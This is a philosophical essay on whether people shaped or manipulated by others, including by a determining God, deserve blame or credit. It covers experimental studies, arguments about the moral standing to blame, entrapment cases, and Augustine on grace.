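A shaped person can be fully to blame, but many philosophers think that shaping usually lowers his blame without removing it. Montminy and Tinney take this view of Professor Plum because doing right is harder for him. In *Manipulation and Degrees of Blameworthiness* (2018), they explain this difficulty in terms of how responsive a person is to reasons, meaning roughly how readily he notices a reason against an act and lets it stop him. The thief can see why he should not rob a shopkeeper, but because he has heard since infancy that shopkeepers deserve it, he may have to work harder to act on that reason.

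This reduction in blame is consistent with individualism, because a boy who picked up the same contempt in a chaotic orphanage, where nobody planned anything, would find honesty just as hard and would deserve the same reduction. The mother deserves blame for what she set out to do and did, and her son's reduced blame does not make her guiltier.

Kaiserman describes a case that shows why blame can seem to move to the shaper. A runaway trolley is heading for ten people, and a man can switch it to a track where it will kill one. He is only moderately moral and moderately suggestible. Neither the chance to save nine lives nor a hypnotist's command would be enough to make him act, but the two together are. The larger the part hypnosis played, the more the hypnotist's act contributed to the death and the less the man was acting on reasons. The hypnotist's responsibility rises as the man's falls,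 but both changes come from the strength of the hypnosis.

Philosophers who think that a manipulator's intentions in themselves excuse people must reject individualism. On their view, the boy from the orphanage has less of an excuse than the thief, even if they are alike in every other way. But this does not mean that blame is a fixed amount to be divided between people. If Diana is mad, as Mele allowed, and her plan still reduces Ernie's blame, no one else takes on the blame he loses.

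Todd used this kind of reduction in blame against compatibilism in *A new approach to manipulation arguments*, and Tierney replied that a compatibilist can accept it. *Manipulation and mitigation* (2013) criticizes her reply but claims that compatibilists can answer Todd with an equally strong parallel argument. Since Todd raised the objection, they only need to match his argument. A theological determinist who accepts the reduction has a further problem, because she believes God shaped everyone. Every sinner would then deserve somewhat less blame than people suppose, and an accurate judge would have to take that into account.

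These disputes concern drastic manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that few philosophers have asked whether ordinary manipulation, such as playing on a friend's guilt, also makes its target less responsible.

### The government and the workers

*Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015) reports five psychology studies that tested whether people blame a person less when someone else intended the deed. The participants were American users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. In the main story, a government destroys farm machinery and food stores, causing a severe shortage. Industrial workers hear on the government news channel that a village has spare food, and they raid it, stealing food and killing innocent people. Some participants read that the government planned all this to start a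 war. Others read that it destroyed the machinery and food by accident and felt terrible about what followed. The workers know nothing about a plan, so their situation is the same in both versions.

Participants then rated how far they agreed that the workers should be blamed. Higher numbers mean more agreement.

| Study | Participants | What differed between the groups | Blame for those who did the deed |
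|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | The government caused the shortage on purpose or by accident | 4.35 if on purpose, 5.32 if by accident |
| 2 | 334 | The workers raided the village the government had in mind, or another one | 3.89 if the intended village, 4.27 if another |
| 3 | 123 | Same as Study 1, with added questions about what caused the attack | 4.21 if on purpose, 5.06 if by accident |
| 4a | 189 | On purpose or by accident, in four different stories | 0.96 lower if on purpose |
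| 4b | 405 | Same as Study 4a, with fewer questions | 0.73 lower if on purpose |
| 5 | 300 | Same four stories, with a question about the situation | 4.20 if on purpose, 5.15 if by accident |

People blamed the workers less when the government had planned the attack. Phillips and Shaw think this is because people see the government as having made the workers attack. In Study 3, participants agreed more strongly that the government caused the attack when the government had intended it (5.02 against 3.98), and these answers statistically accounted for part of the drop in blame for the workers.

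Study 4 tested the pie explanation, that the workers were blamed less because the government took more of the blame. Participants rated how far the shaper had caused the deed and how badly the shaper had behaved. They condemned deliberate shapers much more harshly, but this did not explain why they judged the people who did the deed more leniently, whereas their causation ratings did. The larger Study 4b gave the same result. Study 2 is also evidence against the pie explanation, since participants blamed the government almost equally in both versions (6.05 and 6.01) but still judged the workers differently.

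Study 5 tested whether readers had imagined a worse shortage when the government caused it deliberately. Readers were no more inclined to say that the situation caused the attack, which suggests they had not. But they were much more inclined to say that the shaper made the workers, or the wrongdoers in the other stories, do what they did (5.27 against 3.51).

Studies 4 and 5 are good evidence against these two rival explanations, but weaker evidence for Phillips and Shaw's own, because someone who had already decided to excuse the workers would also say "the government made them do it." In Study 3, Phillips and Shaw tested whether the blame ratings explained the causation ratings instead. That reverse explanation fell just short of statistical significance, while theirs only just reached it, so the study does little to settle which judgment comes first.

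Study 2 also has a flaw. In both versions, the workers hear that the village of Shaki has spare food. In one they raid Shaki, and in the other they raid Nobi, on the opposite side of the country. Phillips and Shaw take the difference in blame to show that the deed must match the shaper's intention. But starving people who hear that one village has food but attack another may simply seem less desperate and more vicious.

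David Lagnado and Shelley Channon found no such reduction in an earlier experiment. In one of their stories, a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre ignores the call. Participants blamed the centre no less when the overdose was deliberate. Phillips and Shaw point out that the wife wanted her husband to die but did not intend the centre to ignore her. This supports the view that people respond to a plan for the second person's act, not just to the presence of another wrongdoer.

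### Seven experiments on manipulation

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, investigated which features of manipulation matter. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using variations on six stories. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks over a table, sending a man called Cedric backwards to his death. At the other extreme, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather do that than be scalded.

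Each experiment after the first changed one feature of the tourist's part. The researchers combined ratings of moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation into a single score from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. The table gives the average score for the person in the businessman's position in versions where his own part was more deliberate or more human.

| Experiment | Feature of the first person's part | Score with it | Score without it | Did it lower responsibility? |
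|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full manipulation, instead of a non-human cause | 3.52 | 5.74 | Yes |
| 2 | Being human | 2.75 | 2.77 | No |
| 3 | Acting intentionally | 3.63 | 3.96 | No, though it came close |
| 4 | Foreseeing the second person's act | 4.20 | 3.92 | No |
| 5 | Intending the second person's act | 5.47 | 5.83 | Yes |
| 6 | Intending the death as well | 4.87 | 5.44 | Yes, if the second person also intended it |
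| 7 | Bypassing the second person's reasoning | 3.63 | 5.42 | Yes, by far the most of any single feature |

Experiment 5 comes closest to repeating Phillips and Shaw's result, and it found a small effect. Bypassing had a much larger effect and was the only feature that brought the average below the midpoint for a person who meant to kill. When the tourist only arranged for hot coffee to spill, people still held the businessman responsible, though a little less firmly.

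Murray and Lombrozo also found that the second person's state of mind affected how people rated the first. In Experiments 1, 5 and 6, the first person got lower ratings when the second person's part was more deliberate, even though nothing the second person did could have influenced the first. This looks like people dividing a fixed pie of blame, but in Experiment 5 the first person's score fell by much less than the second person's rose. When the first person intended the second person's act, the second person's score rose from 3.59 if he merely foresaw the death to 5.47 if he meant to kill, while the first person's score fell from 5.43 to 4.95.

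They explain this by saying that people consider how reliably the death depends on each person's intentions. A mob boss who hires a killer has less control over the murder than one who does it himself, since the killer may disobey. This is close to the reliability test that Blomberg rejects. In Experiment 6, the first person foresaw the whole chain of events in every version, yet he still got somewhat lower ratings when the second person meant to kill. If Blomberg is right that foresight is what matters, people judge the first person slightly too leniently.

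Other research fits the general pattern. Murray and Lombrozo report that Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's cases of Professor Plum and found that people denied Plum's responsibility only when someone had directly and intentionally implanted his desires. A brain tumour that had the same effect excused him less. Chandra Sripada found that people excuse a manipulated killer partly because they think the act does not express his "deep self", the kind of person he really is. In *Blame Mitigation*, Daigle and Demaree-Cotton (2021) studied mitigating circumstances more generally and found that two beliefs together helped explain why people blamed the wrongdoer less. People thought that he was less able to know he was doing wrong and that the act reflected his deep self less.

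### Can ratings show who is to blame?

Murray and Lombrozo use their results against manipulation arguments, which have two premises: a manipulated person is not responsible, and determinism is no different from manipulation. Their participants judged a manipulated person not responsible only when the manipulator bypassed that person's reasoning. Determinism as such does not bypass anyone's reasoning, since a person in a deterministic world can still act on his own deliberation. So if manipulated people are not responsible because their reasoning was bypassed, the second premise is false.

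That is a reasonable reply to an argument that relies on people's reactions to drugs and brain implants. It does not answer an argument about Ernie, whose reasoning Diana never bypassed, because none of the seven experiments included anyone whom another person designed before birth. A critic who is confident that Ernie is innocent can also say that the participants in such studies have not thought hard enough. Still, the ratings show that a philosopher should not call a verdict obvious when most people who read a similar story reject it.

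The results are less informative about how much blame people assign. In both sets of studies, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "the workers should be blamed". Someone who moves from "agree" to "somewhat agree" may think the workers deserve less blame, or may only be less sure that they deserve it. The results therefore fit the idea that shaping reduces blame without removing it, but they are not direct evidence for that idea.

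An average also can't show whether people are judging well. If Kaiserman's individualism is correct, the workers' blame cannot depend on a plan they knew nothing about, and Phillips and Shaw have discovered a widespread error. But if the philosophers who focus on the manipulator are correct, the participants noticed something that matters. Both views are consistent with all the experimental results. De Marco and Cyr judged that Sally is no more to blame if her psychologists wanted her to kill a different neighbour. Phillips and Shaw's participants blamed the workers slightly more for raiding the wrong village, but that difference does not show that De Marco and Cyr were wrong.

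Applying the results to a God who determines everything is also risky. Latham and Tierney (2022), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, note that the person in a manipulation case is usually the only manipulated person in the world, whereas determinism covers everyone. They argue that this difference matters for our practice of holding people responsible. When a reader excuses the businessman, she compares him with people who drank ordinary coffee. If God determines every choice, including the reader's, there is no such group to compare him with.

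## May whoever shaped a choice blame the one who made it?

In the Book of Exodus, Moses demands that Pharaoh free the enslaved Israelites, and Pharaoh refuses through one plague after another. In some verses Pharaoh hardens his own heart, while in others God hardens it so that Pharaoh will keep refusing and God can display his power. God then punishes Pharaoh for refusing. Visala (2022), in *How Might Experimental Philosophy and Ethics Help to Solve the Problem*, asks whether Pharaoh is still responsible, whether God was justified in manipulating him, and whether God has lost the right to blame him. Even if Pharaoh is responsible and God was justified in manipulating him, God may still have lost the right to blame him.

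In Romans 9, St Paul discusses Pharaoh and writes that God has mercy on whomever he chooses and hardens whomever he chooses. He then imagines someone asking why God still finds fault, since nobody can resist his will. Paul replies by asking who a mere human being is to answer back to God, and he compares God to a potter who may make what he likes from his clay. He is challenging the objector's right to complain, not arguing that Pharaoh was guilty. But the potter's authority over the clay explains why he may make a crooked pot, not why he may blame the pot for being crooked.

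### Two ways to silence a critic

Much recent work on standing, the moral position that entitles someone to blame, began with an essay by the philosopher G. A. Cohen about who may condemn terrorists. Someone accused of wrongdoing can deny the act, justify it, or offer an excuse. She can also challenge the critic's right to accuse her, and Cohen describes two retorts that do this.

One reply is "look who's talking". When Shapiro scolds Goldstein for missing an evening at the club, Goldstein points out that Shapiro missed two the week before. The other is "you're involved in it yourself", which applies when the critic ordered the act, asked for it, or sold the weapons used in it. In one of Cohen's examples, a Nazi officer orders a subordinate to do something terrible and threatens to kill him if he refuses. The subordinate ought to refuse and die, but if he obeys, other people can condemn him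 and the officer cannot.

King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, recalls a television advertisement in which a father finds drugs in his son's room and demands to know where the boy learned to use them. "I learned it by watching you," the boy shouts. He is making two retorts at once, that his father takes drugs too and that his father taught him to. King points out that the father does manage to blame his son. Lacking moral standing makes blame illegitimate but not impossible, whereas a court will not hear a case from someone without legal standing.

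The retort "Look who's talking" hardly works against God, because a bicycle thief cannot say that God steals bicycles too. The second retort is more promising, because on all the main accounts of providence God gave the thief his abilities and could have stopped him. On a determinist's account, God also made sure that the thief would steal.

Whether God may blame people for choices he shaped is a different question from the problem of evil, which asks whether a perfect being could have made a world like this one, as Todd argues in *Does God have the moral standing to blame?* (2018). Cohen seems to think that involvement in an act can remove a critic's standing to blame, even if the critic did nothing wrong. If so, a perfect God with an excellent reason for hardening Pharaoh's heart might still lack the standing to blame him. A creator with faults, on the other hand, might have that standing,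 just as ordinary people with faults can blame a burglar.

### Why may Diana not blame Ernie?

Todd first wrote about standing in order to attack compatibilism. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), he returned to the goddess Diana, who designs Ernie before birth so that he will murder Jones. Philosophers had mostly asked whether the rest of us may blame Ernie. Todd asked whether Diana may, and he expected even compatibilists to say no. He then put God in her place, because Diana might lack standing simply for being wicked. His argument runs:

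1. If God determines everything, he cannot blame us for our wrong acts, even if we meet every compatibilist condition for responsibility.
2. The best explanation of this is incompatibilism.
3. So incompatibilism is true.

A compatibilist will want to say that Ernie is guilty but that God is too involved to blame him. Todd answered that involvement removes standing to blame only if it was wrong in itself or reduced the other person's freedom. A perfect God does nothing wrong, and compatibilists themselves say that determining a choice need not make it less free. They therefore seem unable to explain why God would lack the standing to blame Ernie.

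King objects that the incompatibilist explanation is too general. If Ernie is innocent because something determined his choice, then nobody may blame him, including Jones's family. Yet it seems especially wrong for God to blame him, and the explanation should include what is special about God.

He then looks for cases in which someone loses the standing to blame another person because they were involved in what that person did, even though their involvement was permissible and left the other person free. Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight and has promised his family that he will, to a restaurant beside a wonderful ice cream shop, and Linus gives in. Even if Charlie sincerely expected Linus to resist, it would be unfair for him to scold Linus. In another case, Abe and Beatrix plan a hostage rescue in which Beatrix has to assault a kidnapper, and Abe cannot blame her for the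 assault. The restaurant case is fairly persuasive, but the rescue case is not, because if the assault was justified, nobody else may blame Beatrix for it either.

King's other argument starts from the claim that God was right to include the murder of Jones in his plan. If he was, the murder must have been necessary for some greater good. King compares this with a case in which Cain goes out to kill Abel for selfish reasons and shoots a man he mistakes for Abel. The man is a terrorist about to set off a bomb that would kill millions, and Seth, who is watching, knows all this. Cain's motives are vile, but Seth was hoping Cain would fire, so Seth can hardly be angry that he did.

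Seth had no part in the shooting, so if he lacks standing to blame the shooter, it is because he wanted the shooting to happen. That creates a difficulty for believers as well as for God. A theological determinist who is sure that every murder serves a greater good is in something like Seth's position whenever she reads about a murder, even though she does not know what the good is.

Two other compatibilists trace the problem to the manipulator. In *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* (2018), Michael McKenna argues that the manipulator lacks standing because she intended to cause the wrong. Benjamin Matheson argues that Diana would be blaming in bad faith, since someone who plans a murder in such detail and knowingly brings it about must approve of it to some extent. He adds that manipulating a person may by itself remove the manipulator's standing to blame him, whether or not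 she approves of what he does.

Matheson supports that last suggestion by separating manipulation from determinism. Suppose Diana had left a tiny chance that Ernie would spare Jones. Nothing would then have determined the murder, but it would seem just as wrong for her to blame him. Now suppose she had made the zygote with no idea what would come of it. She would have determined Ernie's whole life, yet she could apparently blame him as legitimately as anyone else could. An incompatibilist will insist that this second Ernie is innocent, but that does not explain why Diana may not blame the first Ernie, and a general explanation of why she may not blame him should cover the case where the murder was not determined.

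### What the order reveals

In a later paper, Todd considers whether compatibilists should instead reject his first premise and accept that God may blame people he has determined. He begins with two commanders in a Nazi death camp. Steffen, a typical Nazi, orders a guard, Thomas, to watch the fence and sound the alarm if prisoners escape. Thomas sounds it, and the Nazis execute the prisoners. Steffen obviously cannot blame Thomas. The other commander, Jonas, is secretly working against the regime. He has to send someone, so he gives the same order to Thomas, who he thinks is the guard most likely to show mercy. When Thomas sounds the alarm, it seems that Jonas may condemn him.

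The two commanders are equally involved, so Todd concludes that involvement matters only as evidence of whether a critic is committed to the values the act violates. On his account, people who lack that commitment lose their standing to blame. Commitment means at least accepting a value as genuine and having some motivation to live by it. Cohen's retorts are then the same complaint, because a critic's past conduct and his part in the act can each show that he does not care about the value.

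This account easily allows the open theist's God to blame people, since he leaves their choices to them. Derk Pereboom has doubts about blame even from that God. He cites a 2002 New Zealand study of boys who had a weakened version of a certain gene and had been abused. Eighty-five per cent of them turned to criminal or antisocial behaviour. God could have prevented both the genetic defect and the abuse, so Pereboom suspects it would be disingenuous for God to express frustration with the boys. Todd replies that God would take such disadvantages into account, and that we may sometimes blame people we chose not to stop. In his example, a terrorist threatens to kill twenty people unless Nigel kills five. Nigel refuses, the terrorist kills the twenty, and Nigel may certainly blame him.

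A God who determines Jones to lie is harder to defend. The philosopher William Hasker writes that a God who was angry about events that are exactly as he wants would suffer from something like schizophrenia. Todd answers that God can dislike the lie and still prefer the world that contains it, without changing his mind about lying, just as an author can put a lie in a story without approving of lying. Albert Einstein complained that such a God would be passing judgment on himself when he punished people. Todd disagrees because God did not lie. God brought it about that Jones lied, and believes he was right to do so. If God was not right to do so, the objection is really the problem of evil.

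Paul Russell, a compatibilist, takes a position between these two. He thinks that people whom God controls could be answerable to one another but not to God. Todd finds this absurd. He says that if God has made people free and responsible, they must be distant enough from God for him to blame them. He concludes that compatibilists should be "compatibilists all the way through" and accept that God may blame anyone whose actions he determines. Todd, who is not a compatibilist, considers this a drawback of the view. Readers who cannot accept it have a reason to become incompatibilists.

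Russell's position is less strange than Todd suggests, since the thief's mother is in no position to denounce the thief even if the shopkeeper is. But Todd is right that Russell needs to explain why the controller in particular may not denounce the person he controls.

### Mob Hit

Justin Capes offers an explanation in *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame*, using a case he calls Mob Hit. Gangsters have kidnapped the children of a psychologist called Jen and will harm them unless she gets someone to hit her in the face in anger, without telling him why. One of her patients, George, is a peaceful man who has never hit anyone, but he is sensitive about his looks. At their next appointment, Jen stands within reach and insults his appearance until he slaps her, and the gangsters return her children unharmed.

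Capes imagines that Jen then berates George, sends a film of the session to the police and presses charges. Most people would probably think this outrageous. Yet Jen was arguably justified in provoking him, and George was not justified in hitting her. Capes also specifies that nothing determined George's choice, so he could have kept his temper and deserves at least some blame. Neither of Todd's two conditions for losing standing, wrongful involvement and reduced freedom, is therefore met. Blaming George would be no better if Jen waited until her children were safe, so the problem isn't simply that she has more urgent things to do.

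According to Capes, to blame someone is to take a stand against what he did. Jen cannot honestly do that, because all things considered she wanted George to hit her and did everything she could to make him. God is in the same position if he determines a sin in order to achieve some good. Capes is writing about resentment, indignation and punishment, not every kind of criticism, so Jen could still tell George that hitting people is wrong.

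This also answers Todd's claim that God has condemned lying all along. Jen sincerely disapproves of violence in general, but she cannot condemn *this* slap in good faith. Capes changes the story of Jonas to make the same point. In the new version, Jonas needs a prisoner caught to protect his cover, so he sends Mark, the guard least likely to show mercy, and threatens to have him shot if he disobeys. Jonas hates what he is doing and is as committed as ever to saving lives. But if he later rebuked Mark for sounding the alarm, Mark could fairly reply that Jonas had picked him because he would sound it.

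Mob Hit is an imperfect test because Jen is George's psychologist and uses what she learned in confidence to hurt him. Some of the outrage at her pressing charges may be about that betrayal, which has no clear parallel in God's case. The case of Mark is better in this respect because Jonas betrays no confidence.

Todd could reply that Jen may blame George for his motive, even if not for the slap. This would help a manipulator who needed only the act. If the gangsters had asked for any slap, Jen could object to the rage behind it. But they asked for an angry one, so she needed the rage too. King similarly argues that God could have given Ernie better motives, and would have unless the plan required bad ones. A determining God has chosen the malice as well as the murder, so no part of the crime is left for him to condemn.

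A determinist might say instead that sins are side effects that God foresees but does not intend. Capes agrees that someone can foresee a side effect and still have the standing to blame others for it. If he makes his children go to a family party, knowing they will probably sulk, he may still tell them off when they do. But he would have made them behave well if he could. The compatibilist's God could have made everyone behave well, which suggests he had a use for their sins.

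Justin Mooney's subtler defence is that God can foresee a necessary means without intending it, just as a man who raises his arm does not intend each nerve signal that lifts it. Capes replies that a person can do something intentionally without forming a separate intention to do it, as a typist does with every letter of a sentence. In his view, God likewise brings about each sin intentionally, because he does so for a reason as part of his plan. This is a good reply, since a typist has little standing to complain about a letter he typed, even if he formed no separate intention to type it.

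This argument usually doesn't apply to the Molinist's God, because he may put people in situations where he knows they will sin even though he doesn't want them to sin. But if he put Judas near the priests *so that* Judas would betray Jesus, he is in Jen's position, even though Judas chose freely.

### Anger without a question

In *Determinism and Divine Blame*, Churchill (2017) defends God's standing to blame by arguing that blame need not include a demand that the wrongdoer explain himself. People who blame often ask how the wrongdoer could have done such a thing. God could not sincerely ask Judas that, because God knows that his own decision is the fundamental explanation. But Hamlet blames Claudius without any interest in hearing him explain himself. Churchill also cites novelists who say they get angry with their own characters, to show that a determining God's anger would at least be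 intelligible.

Capes accepts that God could blame Judas without asking for an explanation. He thinks the insincerity lies in God's opposing an act that God himself wanted and arranged. He suspects that novelists can be angry with their characters only because they temporarily treat them as independent people. Even if we can understand God's anger, it may not be appropriate, since understanding a jealous man's anger doesn't make it appropriate either. Churchill also leaves open whether God may punish people for what he determined them to do. For Pharaoh, that question matters at least as much as whether God may be angry.

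### Entrapment

Governments face a version of this problem when the police tempt someone to commit a crime. In Todd's example, a private citizen does the tempting. Bob knows that Fred keeps burgling his house but cannot prove it, so he invites Fred over, leaves something valuable in view and films him taking it. Todd thinks Bob may blame Fred for the theft, even though Bob wanted it to happen. Capes suspects that we are really thinking of the earlier burglaries, which Fred committed without any help. If Fred had never stolen anything and Bob had worked to make him start, it would be much less clear that Bob could blame him.

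Something similar may be true of Pharaoh. Before God hardened his heart, he had kept the Israelites in slavery, made their work harsher and refused to release them. If those acts were his own doing, God could condemn him for them and might have been entitled to punish him. The only acts God could not honestly hold against him are the later refusals, which God wanted and produced. A theological determinist cannot use this defence, because she believes God determined the earlier crimes too.

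Courts have given different reasons for refusing to punish people the police have entrapped. In *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), a Prohibition agent posing as a tourist kept asking a man for whiskey, and talked about their service in the same army division, until the man fetched some. The Supreme Court reversed the man's conviction. Most of the justices reasoned that he was not guilty, because Congress had not meant the law to cover an otherwise innocent person officials had lured into breaking it. Justice Owen Roberts thought courts should refuse to take part in such prosecutions. The House of Lords came closer to his view in *R v Looseley* (2001). In English law entrapment is not a defence, but a judge can stop the trial because the state should not lure people into crime and then prosecute them for it.

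The English approach, which treats entrapment as a problem of standing, fits the moral case better. The man who fetched the whiskey could have said no. A real tourist would have tempted him just as much, but American courts do not allow the defence when a private person did the tempting. If temptation made people innocent, it would not matter who had tempted them. The courts' distinction makes sense if the state loses its right to punish an offence by arranging it.

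### Rulers who judge what they have made

Capes's argument implies that any ruler who forms people and then judges them loses the right to condemn the wrongs it wanted and arranged. One test is whether the ruler's plan would have failed if the subject had behaved well. The first Jonas would have been delighted if Thomas had let the prisoners go, but Jen would have been desperate if George had kept his temper. A government that neglects its schools to save money may foresee more theft but would be glad of less, so on this test it can still condemn thieves. A government that trained children to steal so that people would want more police could not condemn those children when they grew up and stole.

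King's view is stricter, since Charlie did not want Linus to eat the ice cream. On a view like this, the government with the neglected schools might have to be more careful about how it spoke to the thieves, even if it never wanted anyone to steal. The legal philosophers Victor Tadros, Antony Duff and Gary Watson have discussed whether a state may hold people criminally responsible for crimes in which it is arguably complicit.

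Visala, drawing on the philosopher Marcia Baron, allows that parents may sometimes manipulate their children for the children's own good, and a ruler might claim to be in a parent's position. This defends shaping a choice, but not blaming the person who made it. It also does not cover Pharaoh, whom God hardened for other purposes.

The ruler also cannot solve the problem by appointing someone else to judge on its behalf. An English judge who stops a trial for entrapment had no part in the police operation, but the court and the police act for the same state. The ruler may still lock up a dangerous man to protect other people, as long as it does not claim that he deserves it. The people he hurt still have standing to blame him. If Judas deserves blame, for example, the other disciples may condemn him even if God has no standing to.

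## Who gets the credit when someone is made good?

A God who determines every choice determines the good ones too, so if he planned Judas's betrayal, he also planned every occasion when someone gave a coat to a beggar. Many theologians credit good deeds to God and blame human beings for bad ones, though one might expect that if God shares the blame for the betrayal, he also shares the credit for the coat.

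### God crowns his own gifts

Early in the fifth century a Roman heiress called Demetrias took a vow of virginity, and the monk Pelagius wrote her a letter of advice. As the North African bishop Augustine quotes the letter, Pelagius told her that her rank and wealth came from her relatives, but that only she could have given herself her spiritual riches, so people are right to praise her for them. Pelagius had a point, because nobody deserves credit for inheriting an estate, and if holiness also comes from outside, it is hard to see why a holy woman deserves more credit than a rich one.

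Augustine, in *Letter CLXXXVIII*, agreed that such riches can exist only *in* Demetrias, but he called it "unmixed poison" to say that they come only *from* her. This distinction partly answers Pelagius. Her kindness, unlike an estate, is part of her, so anyone who praises it is praising her. But good looks are also part of a person without coming from her, and they earn no moral credit. So Augustine has to add that kindness works through what she thinks and chooses, much as a compatibilist would say.

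Augustine's best-known remark on the subject, that God crowns his own gifts when he crowns our merits, comes from a letter to Sixtus, a priest in Rome. Augustine later explained that he wrote it against people who said God gives grace, his undeserved help, according to merit. If they were right, a good person could boast of himself. According to *Possible New Understandings of the Theology of Grace* (2019), a monk named Florus found the letter in a bishop's library around 425, and this started a crisis in his monastery at Hadrumetum, in what is now Tunisia. Some monks concluded that people have no free will. Augustine told them to deny neither grace nor free will, and asked how God could judge the world if nobody had free will.

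In *Of Grace and Free Will*, written for the same monks, Augustine compares two stages of St Paul's life. Paul was persecuting Christians when God changed him, so he had earned only punishment. Near the end of his life, he wrote that he had fought a good fight and that a just judge would give him a crown. Augustine agrees that God awards the crown as something owed, but says God can do so only because he first gave Paul something he was not owed. To anyone who thinks his merits come from himself alone, Augustine answers, "It is His own gifts that God crowns, not your merits."

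First Things' *Eschatological merit* cites the theologian Alister McGrath's observation that the saying concerns the final reward of eternal life, not the moment when God first accepts a sinner. Augustine was therefore denying only that Paul had any good merits before grace changed him.

A version of this became official Catholic teaching at the Council of Trent. The bishops there compared Christ to a vine and good people to its branches, which draw strength from him before, during and after every good work. They wrote that a good person's justice is her own because it is inherent in her, and God's because he infused it, and that God is so generous that he wants his gifts to be her merits. They also condemned the view that nobody can refuse grace, so their teaching leaves her something to do that God has not already done.

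The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* attributes the merit of good works first to God's grace and then to the faithful. It adds that nobody has a strict right to any merit before God or can earn the grace that begins a conversion. This gives God priority without treating credit as a fixed amount to be divided, so the teaching avoids the pie fallacy. A good deed can be entirely God's gift, and the person can still deserve a reward for it.

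### Good deeds to God, bad deeds to us

Augustine takes a much less generous view of what people do without grace. He writes that any merits that come from yourself are evil, and that good merits are God's gifts. So a woman who gives away her coat should thank God for her generosity, but a man who steals one may not blame God for the theft. A sceptic will suspect Augustine of choosing these rules so that God always gets the credit and never the blame.

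Augustine's account of how people go wrong suggests a way to justify crediting God for good acts without blaming him for bad ones. He writes that if grace merely withdraws, a person falls. On the privation theory, God could be the source of the goodness in a good act without being the source of the lack of goodness in a bad one. This justification depends on the theory surviving the objections to it, and it is weak if God determines when the lack will occur. It may also give human beings more credit than Augustine wanted. If a limp is due to a crooked leg, as in Aquinas's comparison, then an even stride is partly due to a sound leg. Augustine would have to reply that God made the leg sound, which raises the question of whether God is also responsible for leaving the other leg crooked.

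Intention supports part of the asymmetry. An open theist can say that God wanted Judas to be loyal, so God would have deserved some credit for his loyalty and deserves no blame for his treachery. A determinist has to say that God intended both, but can add that God valued loyalty for itself and used treachery only as a means to something else. Neither reply explains why the human being should get less credit than blame, since the woman meant to help the beggar just as much as the thief meant to steal the coat.

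Ordinary judgments about side effects also count against God. Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will also affect the environment, and who says he doesn't care about that effect. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent of participants said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. People seem to blame an indifferent person for the harm he foresees but give him little credit for the good. By that standard, a God who foresaw human sins without intending them would be harder to excuse.

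The philosopher Susan Wolf defends a different asymmetry. In *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980), she argues that a person can deserve praise for a good act even if she could not have done otherwise, but deserves blame for a bad one only if she could have. On her view, responsibility depends on the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who sees a drowning child and cares so much that she cannot stay on the beach has exercised that ability. It would be odd to give her less credit than a swimmer who might easily have walked away. Someone who lets the child drown because he was incapable of caring lacked that ability, so on Wolf's view he does not deserve blame.

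Believers have a reason to accept Wolf's claim about praise, because they praise God for his goodness and most of them think that he cannot do wrong. The claim also answers an obvious objection to grace, since Paul could still deserve praise for the life he led even if God changed him so thoroughly that he could no longer have lived as a persecutor. But Wolf's claim about blame works against Augustine. If God determines everything, and this removes a sinner's ability to do right, people deserve credit for their good deeds but not blame for their bad ones, which is almost the reverse of what Augustine wanted. Wolf later argued that the ability to do right might survive physical determinism, in which case sinners could still be blamed. It is harder to see how that ability could survive if God has settled the choice itself.

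Many people's judgments follow Wolf's pattern. In *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise* (2003), David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Peter Salovey compared acts done calmly with acts done on an overwhelming impulse. Participants blamed a man less for smashing a car window if uncontrollable anger drove him to it, but they did not praise him less for giving away his jacket out of uncontrollable sympathy. The psychologists suggested that people assume a man welcomes his kind impulses but not his violent ones. If so, the judgments may depend more on whether people think he accepts the impulse as his own than on whether he could have done otherwise.

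### Diana makes a rescuer

Suppose Diana wants a child to survive a fall into a river thirty years from now. She makes a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a brave and sensible man who will be walking along the bank that day. He sees the child, thinks about the cold and the current, decides he has to try, and pulls her out. Nobody has tampered with his mind since birth, and he would be glad to do it again. Does he deserve the credit?

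A philosopher who takes the hard line will say that Ernie deserves credit for jumping, for the same reason that she blamed the Ernie who committed murder. In her view, this Ernie's courage was working normally when he jumped, and its origin makes no difference. A bypassing theorist will agree, because Diana bypassed nothing in either case.

Philosophers who focus on the manipulator have to give Ernie less credit than a man who did the same thing without a manipulator, and perhaps none. De Marco and Cyr mention several who describe manipulated people as puppets or as extensions of the manipulator's will. Reducing Ernie's credit is harder to accept than reducing the blame was in the murder case. The child's parents would want to thank him, and if they heard about Diana, they would probably thank them both.

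On the bypassing view, a person also gets less credit when the change happens in adult life. Suppose Chuck enjoys killing people, and while he sleeps a team of psychologists replaces his values with those of a very kind woman. He wakes up, sees a child in a river and saves the child.

| View | Ernie, designed to murder | Ernie, designed to rescue | Chuck, made kind overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard line | To blame | Deserves credit | Deserves credit |
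| Bypassing | To blame | Deserves credit | No credit for the first rescue |
| Focus on the manipulator | Less to blame, or not at all | Less credit, or none | Less credit, or none |
| Wolf | Not to blame if he was unable to do right | Deserves credit | Deserves credit if he acts for the right reasons |

Chuck's case is the closest to Paul's. If God simply replaced Paul's values on the road to Damascus, a bypassing theorist should say that Paul's first kind acts afterwards earned him no credit. But Paul then had about thirty years to examine his new values, suffer for them and keep them, so his credit could grow as they became his own. This resembles the Catholic teaching that nobody can merit the first grace but people can merit rewards later. However, the bypassing theorist attributes Paul's later credit to his own reflection, while the bishops at Trent said such merit was still partly Christ's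 work in him.

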